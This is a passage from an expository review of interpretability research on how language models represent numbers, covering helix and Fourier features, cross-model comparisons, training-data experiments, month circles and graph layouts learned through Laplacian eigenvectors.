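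To measure how much of GPT-J's behaviour the helix explains, the researchers used activation patching. They gave the model a different first number, replaced that number's internal representation with the original number's, and recorded how much the logit of the original answer rose. They then repeated the test with three approximations of the original number's representation: the helix, the first nine principal components, and a polynomial in $a$ with as many terms as the helix. The table shows the rise for each approximation as a percentage of the rise for the real representation, with each measured at its best layer.

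| Task | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 85% | 62% |
| Whether $a$ is odd or even | 113% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 71% | 44% |

The helix accounts for most of what GPT-J uses in addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the same numbers in random order had no effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. Removing the helix's directions did about as much damage as removing the whole internal representation. For division and multiplication, the polynomial does as well as the helix or nearly so, which suggests that the circles add little there. The principal components do better than the helix on three of the six tasks, so the model must also use something that the formula leaves out.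 The helix also describes only numbers below 100. GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that the model may represent longer numbers separately.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J adds $a$ and $b$. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert this into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems, with the rest fixed at their average values. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

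The researchers conclude that all three models use the trigonometric algorithm, or Clock. Their evidence for this algorithm is weaker than their evidence for the helix, because they could not isolate the step that multiplies the waves for $a$ by those for $b$. As in the small networks, any method that adds with periodic features should produce waves in $a+b$ near the output, so these waves do not single out the Clock. The helix for $a+b$ also had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and the researchers think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

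The accounts of GPT-2-XL and GPT-J differ as well. Zhou and colleagues found that attention does much of the calculation of remainders in GPT-2-XL, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention in GPT-J mainly moves the two numbers and the MLP layers add them. The two teams used different methods, so the models may be more alike than this suggests. But so far there is much stronger evidence that language models share features than that they share algorithms.

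The helix also complicates the evidence for a logarithmic scale. In GPT-J, the distance between two numbers' internal representations grows more slowly than the difference between the numbers. A logarithmic scale would produce this pattern, but so would circles, because the straight-line distance between two points on a circle grows more slowly than the arc between them. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* planned to look for periodic structure only if magnitude explained the distances poorly, which never happened. Its results therefore show that magnitude dominates the distances, but they don't rule out smaller circles.

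### A direct comparison of eight models

Most of this work examines each model separately and then notes that the results look similar, but Štefánik and colleagues compared models directly. They applied RSA to the input embeddings of number tokens in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, using the embeddings of 1,000 random word pieces as a baseline. Every pair of models agreed more closely on numbers than on the word pieces. Agreement was high both within and between families, but some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less well.

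This is stronger agreement than modular-addition networks show, because two circles with different frequencies would score close to zero on RSA. In modular addition, the choice of frequency is left to chance because relabelling the numbers can turn one frequency into another. Base 10 rules out that relabelling for written numbers, since it makes some periods more useful than others.

The baseline is fairly easy to beat, however. Numbers, unlike random word pieces, have a natural order, so two models that only placed numbers on a line by size would agree much better on numbers than on the word pieces. The directions with the most variance dominate RSA, so a high score may mostly reflect magnitude. A stricter baseline would use other items with a natural order.

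The models also share the same 63 strongest frequencies, which is separate evidence that they represent numbers alike. The researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the results, but chance alone would still produce far less agreement. There are about 500 distinct frequencies for 1,000 numbers, and two random selections of 63 would share only about eight. However, two or three shared features could explain most of the agreement. A pattern that depends only on a number's last two digits can contain just 50 of the 500 frequencies, and a smooth measure of size mainly adds a few of the lowest. Models that encode size and the last two digits would therefore tend to have similar lists of strongest frequencies.

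Štefánik and colleagues also trained sinusoidal probes on six of the models, using numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematical problems. The probes recovered numbers they had not been trained on with over 90% accuracy in most settings and over 80% in all but two. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers, where information about a number is spread over many more directions than in the middle layers.

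A probe trained on one layer of a model usually worked on its other layers too, again except for the first and last. The researchers describe the layers as having interchangeable internal representations of numbers. The probes transfer partly because the residual stream carries over whatever a layer doesn't change. In Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers found that the output of the attention step largely lost the sinusoidal pattern, which persisted mainly because of the residual stream. Since the transfer is between layers of the same model, it doesn't show that a probe for one model would work on another, even after a rotation.

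There is some evidence that the models use the waves for more than addition. When three models got multiplication and division problems wrong, the researchers shifted the models' internal representations towards the sinusoidal pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, the experiment shows that the models can read a result in this form, but not that they compute it with waves.

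### Agreement between models and between runs

The eight models provide fewer than eight independent observations, because models within a family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. The comparison covers at most three families, and these overlap too. All three learned mainly from English text, much of it from the web, and all have a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese might differ, because those languages group large numbers by ten thousands. Levy and Geva's result with two tokenizers is reassuring on that point, but it comes from only two models, both trained largely on English.

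The Phi models' weaker match is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs of the same model differ when only the seed changes. The Pythia suite, which includes the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the helix study, originally had one run for each model size. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced it, estimated that 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (2025) later provided ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differ in their initial weights and in the order and grouping of the training text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares five of the runs at each size, but on general text, not numbers.

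A brief search found no study of number embeddings in the PolyPythias runs. McCann's finding that nine runs of Pythia-70m match after a rotation makes agreement on numbers plausible, but it concerns internal representations in general. Fu and colleagues trained their own models with a few seeds, but reported their results as averages over those seeds. Researchers could apply RSA and the Fourier transform to the ten PolyPythias runs of each size, then check whether the differences between seeds are as large as those between model families. This would be fairly easy, because the runs are public and Pythia's tokenizer has a single token for every number from 0 to 557. It would not show how much larger models vary between seeds, because the largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters, while the smallest Llama and OLMo models that Štefánik and colleagues compared have about a billion.

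## Does the agreement between language models come from arithmetic or from their data?

Language models share the periods 2, 5 and 10, the ones that matter for a number's last digit. Models might learn these periods because they help with arithmetic, or because people count in tens and like round numbers. Comparing existing models can't show which explanation is right, because they all learned from human text that contains both sums and round numbers. Fu and colleagues therefore trained some models on altered text and others only on addition.

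Language models can agree in two ways. In spectral convergence, the number embeddings of different models have peaks at the same frequencies. In geometric convergence, different models arrange numbers so that a linear probe can recover the numbers' remainders.

### Why a peak is not enough

A Fourier transform pools evidence from all the numbers, while a probe classifies each number separately. Suppose one column of an embedding table contains a wave that repeats every ten numbers, plus random noise, and the wave's amplitude is 0.3 times the noise's standard deviation. With 1,000 numbers, the power at period 10 would be more than 20 times the typical power at other frequencies. But the best possible guess at a number's last digit from that column would be right only about 12% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

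Fu and colleagues prove a similar point without noise. They write each number as $n = r + Tm$, where $r$ is its remainder after division by $T$ and $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$ below it. They then place the numbers on a line at

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

The power at period $T$ and its harmonics (periods $T/2$, $T/3$ and so on) depends only on $A$, but whether a probe can read the remainder also depends on $B$. The table gives positions for $T = 10$ and $A = 5$, with the paper's two example values of $B$.

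| Number | Position if $B = 0.03$ | Position if $B = 31$ |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 35.09 | 128 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 124 |
| 41 | 5.12 | 129 |

A linear probe can only cut the line into ten intervals and assign one digit to each. When $B$ is 0.03, every number ending in 7 lies between 35 and 38, and the numbers ending in 8 start at 40. When $B$ is 31, the number 37 lies between 40 and 41. Any long interval then contains all ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so accuracy drops to about 11%.

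By the theorem, for any amount of power at a period, there are embeddings with that much power on which every linear probe fails. The theorem concerns the amount of power, not how far the peak rises above its neighbours. When $T$ is 10, the proof requires $B$ to be more than nine times $A$, which limits the power at period 10 to at most 1.23 times that of its neighbours. In the illustration it is 2.6 times. The noisy column shows that a much more conspicuous peak can be just as uninformative.

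The theorem also states that a linear probe can't beat chance if there is no power at the period or its harmonics, but this is true only of probes that rely on differences between averages. Suppose three even numbers are at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and three odd numbers are at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so there is no power at period 2, yet a cut at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

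### The same text, different networks

To see how often peaks and readable remainders occur without each other, Fu and colleagues trained several model designs, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Two of the designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, are recent. Like an LSTM, they read text one token at a time, but they update their memory with simpler, linear steps. The table shows how well a linear probe could read remainders after division by 10, for two optimizers.

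| Design | Kappa with Muon (%) | Kappa with AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0 |

All these networks had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM's were the most prominent. The same peaks appeared in word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, although kappa was only 29.3%. They also appeared in the counts of how often each number occurs, but a probe on these counts did no better than chance.

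The LSTM is most fairly compared with the transformer that used the same optimizer, which makes the gap 72 points rather than 85. The LSTM also had about half as many weights outside its embedding table as the transformer. But adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's kappa to 39% for remainders after division by 10 and 85% for odd and even. Reading one token at a time is therefore not what prevented the LSTM from learning remainders, which fits the good results of the other two recurrent designs.

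The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its representations of numbers with the same last digit were scattered far more in some directions than others. Its best ratio of the spread between digits to the spread within each digit was about a hundred times lower than the transformer's. Adding residual connections cut the ratio of the largest spread to the smallest from 8,569 to 1,048. Residual connections also change how a network trains, so this doesn't prove that the uneven scatter caused the failure.

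A linear probe can also miss information that a model contains. In the transformer trained with Muon, kappa was 85.4% for remainders after division by 10 but only 63.5% for division by 5, even though the last digit determines both. Working out the remainder for 5 from the predicted last digit would give a kappa of at least 83%. The score for 5 is probably lower because numbers with the same remainder, such as those ending in 2 and 7, form separate clusters that a single linear rule can't easily pick out together.

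### What a model needs from the text

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and Muon fixed and removed different kinds of information from the training text. In some runs, they limited how many tokens the model could attend to at once. In others, they divided each text into segments, capped how many number tokens each segment could contain, and blocked attention between segments. They also swapped runs of numbers between texts, so that 50 might appear where a text originally had 1945. In the most drastic version, they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs overall.

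| Training condition | Kappa for division by 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 85.4 |
| Up to 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Up to 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| 64 tokens visible | 72.0 |
| 8 tokens visible | 51.7 |
| 4 tokens visible | 47.4 |
| 2 tokens visible | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random | about 0 |

The peaks remained in every condition, including the last, where the model could learn only how common each number is. People presumably write 50 more often than 47 or 53, and a preference for multiples of 5 and 10 is enough to make the counts periodic. This weakens any argument from shared peaks alone. The eight models that Štefánik and colleagues compared may have similar lists of strongest frequencies partly because the same numbers are common in their training text. Levy and Geva's circular probes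 are better evidence of a shared code, because they recovered the digits themselves.

Remainders become readable only if the model learns where each number occurs, and it can learn this from several sources. It can still learn from the surrounding words when each segment contains only one number, and from which numbers tend to follow one another when numbers are swapped. Both conditions leave some readable structure, but far less than the original data does.

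The segments with one number never show the model both numbers in a sum. Remainders could still be read from the model, with a kappa of 45.0% for division by 10 and 85.9% for odd and even. Remainders can therefore become readable without worked arithmetic in the training text, though such arithmetic may contribute.

Models with readable remainders do seem to learn arithmetic faster in later training. When the researchers trained both models further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the original model learned faster than the one that had seen randomly redrawn numbers. But the second model had also missed everything else that text can teach about numbers, such as which ones are large, so we can't attribute the whole difference to remainders.

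### From 124 million to 671 billion parameters

Fu and colleagues ran the same test on eight public models, using every number below 1,000 that has its own token. The table shows kappa for six of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Division by 2 | by 5 | by 10 | by 3 | by 7 | by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
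| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

All the models agree on the remainders that the last digit determines. They differ on division by 3, 7 and 9, and only DeepSeek-V3 does well on all three. Size can't be the only reason, because Mamba-2.8B scores much higher on division by 3 than the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B. The models also learned from different text.

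The researchers extended the test to numbers up to 999,999, probing a middle layer at the number's last token. Seven models had near-perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, but all were at chance for 7. The high scores are less impressive for six-digit numbers that a tokenizer splits into two groups of three digits, because the last group alone determines those remainders, while the remainder for 7 depends on both groups.

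### Training on addition alone

If models learn remainders from text without doing sums, they might also learn them from sums alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on two versions of addition, with two seeds for each optimizer. In one version, numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. Every run developed the same peaks, and probes for the remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect.

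In the other version, all the numbers and their sums were below 1,000, so each was a single token. These runs did not agree. With Muon, the peaks appeared at frequencies unrelated to the last digit. With AdamW, one seed suddenly learned to generalise and the other never did. Probe accuracy stayed near chance. This matches an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues, in which GPT-2-XL trained from random weights on single-token addition developed no fast waves.

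The difference comes from how the tokenizer divides the problem. Take 457,812 + 268,305 = 726,117. The model has to produce two tokens:

- 812 + 305 = 1,117, so the last token is 117, with 1 to carry.
- 457 + 268 + 1 = 726, so the first token is 726.

To get the last token right, the model has to give the same answer whether two groups add up to 117 or 1,117, which is addition modulo 1,000. When every sum is below 1,000, the model doesn't need modular addition. The models also used the same embedding table to read numbers and to score answers, so the need for a modular answer affected the embeddings directly.

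This explains why the networks become periodic, but not why they learn periods of 2, 5 and 10 in particular. Fu and colleagues argue that a network that needs power at period 1,000 and its harmonics will also have power at shorter periods that divide 1,000. But with 1,000 numbers, every frequency is a harmonic of period 1,000, so the argument doesn't explain why some periods would have more power than others.

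The symmetry of modular addition may explain part of the agreement. Multiplying every number by 3 modulo 1,000 preserves addition and turns frequency 1 into frequency 3, but no such relabelling can turn a circle with 1,000 separate positions into one with ten. The circles therefore fall into families according to their number of positions. There are 200 circles with 1,000 positions, but only two with ten, two with five, and a single wave that alternates between odd and even numbers. If training favours the small families, separate runs can differ in only a few ways. Modulo a prime, however, all the frequencies belong to one large family. It is unclear why training would favour small families, although the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained modulo 66 had a similar preference.

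Another experiment changed only the tokenizer. On sums of six-digit numbers, a model developed readable remainders when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. This supports the explanation, although undertraining may also have contributed to the difference. Giving each six-digit number its own token takes about a million embeddings, and each gets far less training than it would if there were only a thousand.

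### Other number bases

The choice of base should then affect which remainders a model learns. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases. In base 10, probes perfectly read the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they did so for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks were at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

They explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem modulo 10 into problems modulo 2 and 5, and one modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5. Since 16 is a power of 2, it can't be split into factors that have no common divisor, so they argue that the model has no smaller independent problems to learn. But 113 can't be split either, and networks trained on addition modulo 113 reliably develop periodic features. And in base 16, whether the last digit of a sum is odd or even still depends only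 on whether the last digits of the two numbers are odd or even. The theorem may explain why factors help, but it doesn't explain why nothing readable appeared in base 16.

Another task gives a different result for powers of 2. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two others, with the numbers written in various bases. In base 10, the models were correct only when the answer was a product of 2s and 5s. If the true answer was 15, they gave 5, and if it was 7, they gave 1. In base 2, they learned the seven powers of 2 from 1 to 64, and in base 1,024, also a power of 2, they again got seven answers up to 100 right. So a network can learn divisibility even in a base with only one prime factor. Charton judged the models by their answers, though, and the task requires divisibility in a way that addition doesn't,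 so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

His models could also learn common divisors that can't be identified from a number's last digits, such as 3 in base 1,000. One model using that base gave no new correct answers for about 100 epochs, then learned to recognise 3 as a common divisor within five epochs, followed by multiples of 3.

A task can make a network learn remainders that the notation hides. The strongest example comes from the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number $n$ with $3n+1$. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) reports that transformers learned a calculation based on this sequence more easily in bases divisible by a large power of 2, but even models that used odd bases learned to classify numbers by their remainders after division by powers of 2. They apparently didn't do this by learning a general conversion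 to binary, since in a separate test of conversion between bases, only 8 of 108 models reached 98% accuracy, all where one base was a multiple of the other.

### Months and days

Months are a useful comparison because they form a cycle unrelated to base 10. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange both the months and the days of the week in order around circles. These circles look like the ones in networks trained on modular addition, but text alone can produce them.

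Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how. Methods like word2vec approximately factorise a table of associations between words. The entry for words $i$ and $j$ is roughly

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March have about the same association as June and August. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the table of months almost unchanged.

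This is the shift symmetry that produces Fourier features in modular addition. The table's principal components are pairs of sines and cosines, and the size of each pair depends on how association falls with distance. If it falls exponentially at a rate set by $\sigma$, then with many evenly spaced words the variance at frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \pi^2\sigma^2k^2}$$

The once-a-year wave is always the largest, with up to four times the variance of the twice-a-year wave, so plotting the first two components gives a circle. The size of this wave also explains why models agree on the order of the months around the circle. Multiplying the months' positions by 5 modulo 12 would preserve addition but separate January from February, which often occur in similar contexts.

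The circle doesn't depend on texts that mention several months together. Karkada and colleagues erased all month-to-month associations from a table of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left May out when they computed the components, because it is also a verb.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information because they are associated with particular times of year. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

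The theory covers word embeddings, but the researchers found similar shapes in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Its internal representations were similar for neighbouring years, and also for years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835. They traced the second similarity to the model's tokenizer, which splits years into digits.

The network's design still affects how it arranges features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes small networks trained on artificial data whose correlations followed a circle, a figure of eight or a sphere. Linear and ReLU networks arranged the features similarly when they had two or three hidden dimensions, but differently when they had more.

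A circle that comes from word associations isn't necessarily useful for calculation. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which month comes four months after January. Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 right and Mistral 7B got 125. GPT-2 had the circle but got only 10, slightly fewer than the 12 expected from guessing.

In the two larger models, the researchers replaced the starting month's point on the circle with that of another month, and set the rest of the internal representation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. They concluded that the models calculate with the circles. But the experiment shows only that the model uses the circle to identify the starting month. The answer would change in the same way if the model then converted the month to a number and added normally.

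Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they patched the internal representation of the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output February. Patching in the opposite direction made it output 14, or sometimes 114. The sum appeared in layer 18, but probes found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

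The model adds with waves of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even when the question is about a cycle of 12 months or seven days. Much of the computation takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Deleting them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the layer's other MLP neurons reduced it only to 86%. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so other models may calculate with months differently.

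### Human notation and arithmetic

The evidence clearly favours the data as the source of the peaks, since counting number tokens is enough to produce them. Readable remainders can come from either text without complete sums or sums without other text. When two ordinary language models agree on remainders, we therefore can't tell whether they learned them from sums, other text or both.

The models may agree simply because they reflect human notation. The remainders they all share are those that base 10 favours, and training in base 15 changes which ones a network learns. But in many of these models, a number below 1,000 is a single token, so its digits are not part of the input. Base 10 can influence these models only through how people use numbers and through longer numbers, which are split into groups of digits.

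The notation also reflects the structure of arithmetic. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added, which is why adding column by column works. First digits are just as easy to see on the page but don't have this property. Both 37 + 45 and 31 + 41 add a number starting with 3 to one starting with 4, but the first sum is 82 and the second is 72. A model that learns last digits from recipes and prices can therefore use them to add, and Llama-3.1-8B does use the corresponding waves this way. The two explanations are compatible, because human notation determines which remainders are easy to learn and arithmetic makes those remainders useful.

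The remainders after division by 7 found in DeepSeek-V3 are harder to explain by notation, because no single digit of a decimal number shows whether 7 divides it. They might come from worked arithmetic, computer code or counts of days and weeks in the model's training text. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without mathematical text. If arithmetic is responsible, removing that text should make these remainders much harder to read from the model but affect last digits little.

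## Do networks recover the structure of a graph?

Language models place the months around a circle because neighbouring months occur in similar contexts. Similarly, a network that learns only which nodes are neighbours in any graph could end up with a map of the whole graph. Researchers have looked for such maps in three settings: graphs that a network memorises during training, graphs listed in its input, and graphs that it has to infer from a prompt. In each setting, some found arrangements that resemble the spectral layout, a standard mathematical construction.

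### The Laplacian and the spectral layout

A graph's adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. The degree matrix $D$ has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal. The Laplacian is the difference between them:

$$L = D - A$$

Suppose we give each node $i$ a number $x_i$. Multiplying this list by $L$ replaces each node's number with the sum of its differences from its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that the multiplication only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. If the squares of the numbers add up to 1, the eigenvalue equals

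$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

This sum is the Dirichlet energy, and it is low when neighbours have similar numbers. A cycle of six nodes has six eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | Values at nodes 0 to 5 | Result when used as coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | All nodes at one point |
| 1 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 | Hexagon (with the next row) |
| 1 | 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87 | |
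| 3 | 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 | Triangle, opposite nodes together (with the next row) |
| 3 | 0, 0.87, −0.87, 0, 0.87, −0.87 | |
| 4 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | Odd and even nodes apart |

At node 0, for example, the second row gives 2 × 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is the node's own value times the eigenvalue 1. The spectral layout takes its coordinates from the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues above zero, so it draws this cycle as a hexagon.

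These eigenvectors are the Fourier features of addition modulo 7, but on the graph they are also ordered by eigenvalue. On a cycle of seven nodes, frequencies 1, 2 and 3 have eigenvalues of 0.75, 2.45 and 3.80. In modular addition, these frequencies can be interchanged by relabelling the numbers, but the same relabelling would separate neighbours on the cycle. A network that learns the cycle should therefore tend to favour frequency 1, and we should expect separate runs to agree more than they do in modular addition.

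Separate runs can still learn different coordinates. Two eigenvectors share the eigenvalue 1, and every rotation of the hexagon has the same energy, so the runs can match only up to a rotation or reflection.

### Graphs memorised during training

A network can memorise a graph as a lookup table by giving each node $u$ an embedding $\Phi(u)$ unrelated to the others and storing the edges in a separate matrix $W$. The logit $\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$ is then high only if $u$ and $v$ are neighbours. Alternatively, the network can arrange the embeddings so that $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$ is higher for nodes that are closer together. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call these associative and geometric memory. Both can reproduce every edge, but only geometric memory reflects distances between nodes several steps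 apart.

Their largest experiments used path-star graphs, in which 5,000 or 10,000 arms branch from one central node. Each arm has 5, 6 or 10 nodes, counting the centre. The networks learned every edge in both directions and the complete paths for 75% of the arms. They were then given the end node of one of the other arms and had to produce the path to it from the centre. The first step is the hardest, because a network with only a lookup table would have to trace the whole arm backwards before it could choose the right arm.

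A 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model both learned this first step, with accuracy of up to 100% on arms whose paths they had never seen. Guessing would succeed at most once in 5,000 tries. Both models learned it even when trained on only the first step of each path. A transformer with frozen random embeddings failed to learn the task in 50,000 epochs, which suggests that learning it depends on how training arranges the embeddings. In the successful networks, an arm's end node was embedded closer to the first node of its own arm than to those of other arms. This was also true of networks trained only on edges.

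The large transformers failed, however, if they saw each edge only in the outward direction. They also did much worse on a graph whose arms kept branching, at least when the researchers held out entire branches for testing. Networks that learned the edges first and then the paths reached high accuracy, but it soon collapsed.

The researchers examined the layouts more closely by training small networks on the edges of four small graphs: a path-star with four arms, a 4 × 4 grid, a 15-node cycle, and an irregular graph in two pieces. A transformer, a Mamba model and a simple linear network all developed geometric embeddings. In the transformer trained on the cycle, the similarity between node embeddings declined gradually from each node to the opposite side of the cycle, although it was trained only on pairs of neighbouring nodes.

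The same linear network can also store these graphs purely by lookup. When the researchers froze its embeddings and trained only the matrix between them, it learned the edges in two steps of gradient descent. With trainable embeddings, the geometry took 100 to 200 steps to appear. This comparison is the basis for rejecting four simple explanations of why the geometry arises:

- It doesn't require training on paths, because edges are enough.
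- It isn't forced by a lack of capacity, since the same design can hold a lookup table. It can also arise without weight decay or dropout.
- It isn't easier for gradient descent to find, since the lookup table forms much sooner.
- It isn't much more compact. A lookup table grows with the number of edges and a layout with the number of nodes, and these are about equal in a cycle or a path-star.

The last argument is the weakest. It compares the size of the weights in the lookup matrix with that of the geometric embeddings, but leaves out the embeddings that the lookup table also needs. The researchers acknowledge that a subtler measure of complexity might explain the preference.

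The preference also depends on the training settings. The researchers varied these for the linear network on the cycle, always training for 10,000 steps. After training, they removed the parts of the middle matrix that mix different embedding directions and measured a margin, which is positive when every neighbour still has a higher logit than every other node.

| Spread of initial embeddings | Learning rate | Other settings | Result |
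|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Geometric (margin 7.87) |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Lookup (margin −0.75) |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Strong weight decay | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout of 40% | More geometric |

A higher learning rate favours geometry in this table, but in another experiment a rate of 0.1 was too high for the layout to form. That experiment started from the smaller embeddings, which may explain the difference. In any case, the graph and the design together don't determine which kind of memory a network develops.

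### Where the layout comes from

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to the Laplacian with a still simpler network. It has no middle matrix, so its logits are just $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, and it can't hold an ordinary lookup table. If $V$ is the embedding table and $\eta$ is the learning rate, each training step changes $V$ by

$$\Delta V = \eta\,C V, \qquad C = (D^{-1}A - P) + (D^{-1}A - P)^\top$$

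where $P$ contains the network's current probabilities. If the initial embeddings are large and nearly at right angles to one another, the network gives each node itself as the answer, so $P$ is close to the identity matrix. On a cycle, $C$ then equals $-L$, and each step multiplies a wave with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$.

On the six-node cycle with a learning rate of 0.01, the two hexagon waves would keep 37% of their strength after 100 steps, the triangle waves 5%, and the odd-even wave 2%, if $C$ stayed fixed. The constant wave would keep all of its strength, but it moves every node equally, so it doesn't affect the layout. However, $C$ changes as the probabilities improve. In the researchers' experiments, the smoothest waves stopped shrinking first, while the others continued towards zero. This made the layouts of the cycle and the grid almost two-dimensional, even though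 the embeddings had 100 dimensions.

The researchers describe their proof as informal. It assumes that the eigenvectors stay the same throughout training, which the researchers observed but did not prove. The proof also doesn't explain why deeper networks, which can use a lookup table, so often develop a layout instead. Their layouts are messier, and the researchers conjecture that these networks mix both kinds of memory.

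Network design also affects which waves appear, so two designs can store the same graph with different sets of eigenvectors. Some deeper networks develop a zigzag, in which neighbours are far apart and nodes two steps apart are close together. On the six-node cycle, this is the wave with eigenvalue 4. It helps a network avoid predicting that a node is its own neighbour, and it usually disappears when the researchers add an edge from every node to itself. The simplest network can't use this wave to lower a node's score for itself, because the product of an embedding with itself is never negative.

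### Graphs listed in the input

A network can memorise one graph without being able to work out the structure of a new one. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs that were not in the training data. They used about a million training examples, drawn from about 12 million graphs with 3 to 10 nodes. Each example listed the edges, each followed by a marker, and then the start and end of the path. The researchers kept shuffling the order of the edges and renaming the nodes so that the networks couldn't memorise a particular graph. Two-layer networks reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs, while one-layer networks could not learn the task.

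The researchers compared the networks' internal representations of edges with a spectral layout of the line graph. In a line graph, each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two nodes are neighbours if their edges share an endpoint. The line graph of a six-node cycle is another six-node cycle.

For each of 10,000 graphs, they measured the distances between edges in the network after its first layer, averaged over 100 shuffled copies. They calculated the same distances in the spectral layout, using a Laplacian adjusted for each node's number of neighbours. The best cosine similarities between the two sets of distances were 0.928, 0.907, 0.909 and 0.826 for networks with 1, 2, 4 and 8 attention heads.

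These values are high, but each is the best result from many combinations of up to 20 principal components and 20 eigenvectors. The paper does not compare the fit with that of another distance measure, such as the number of steps between edges, which might fit about as well. Two networks can also closely match the same layout without closely matching each other. If two sets of distances each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a third, their similarity to each other could be as low as 0.62.

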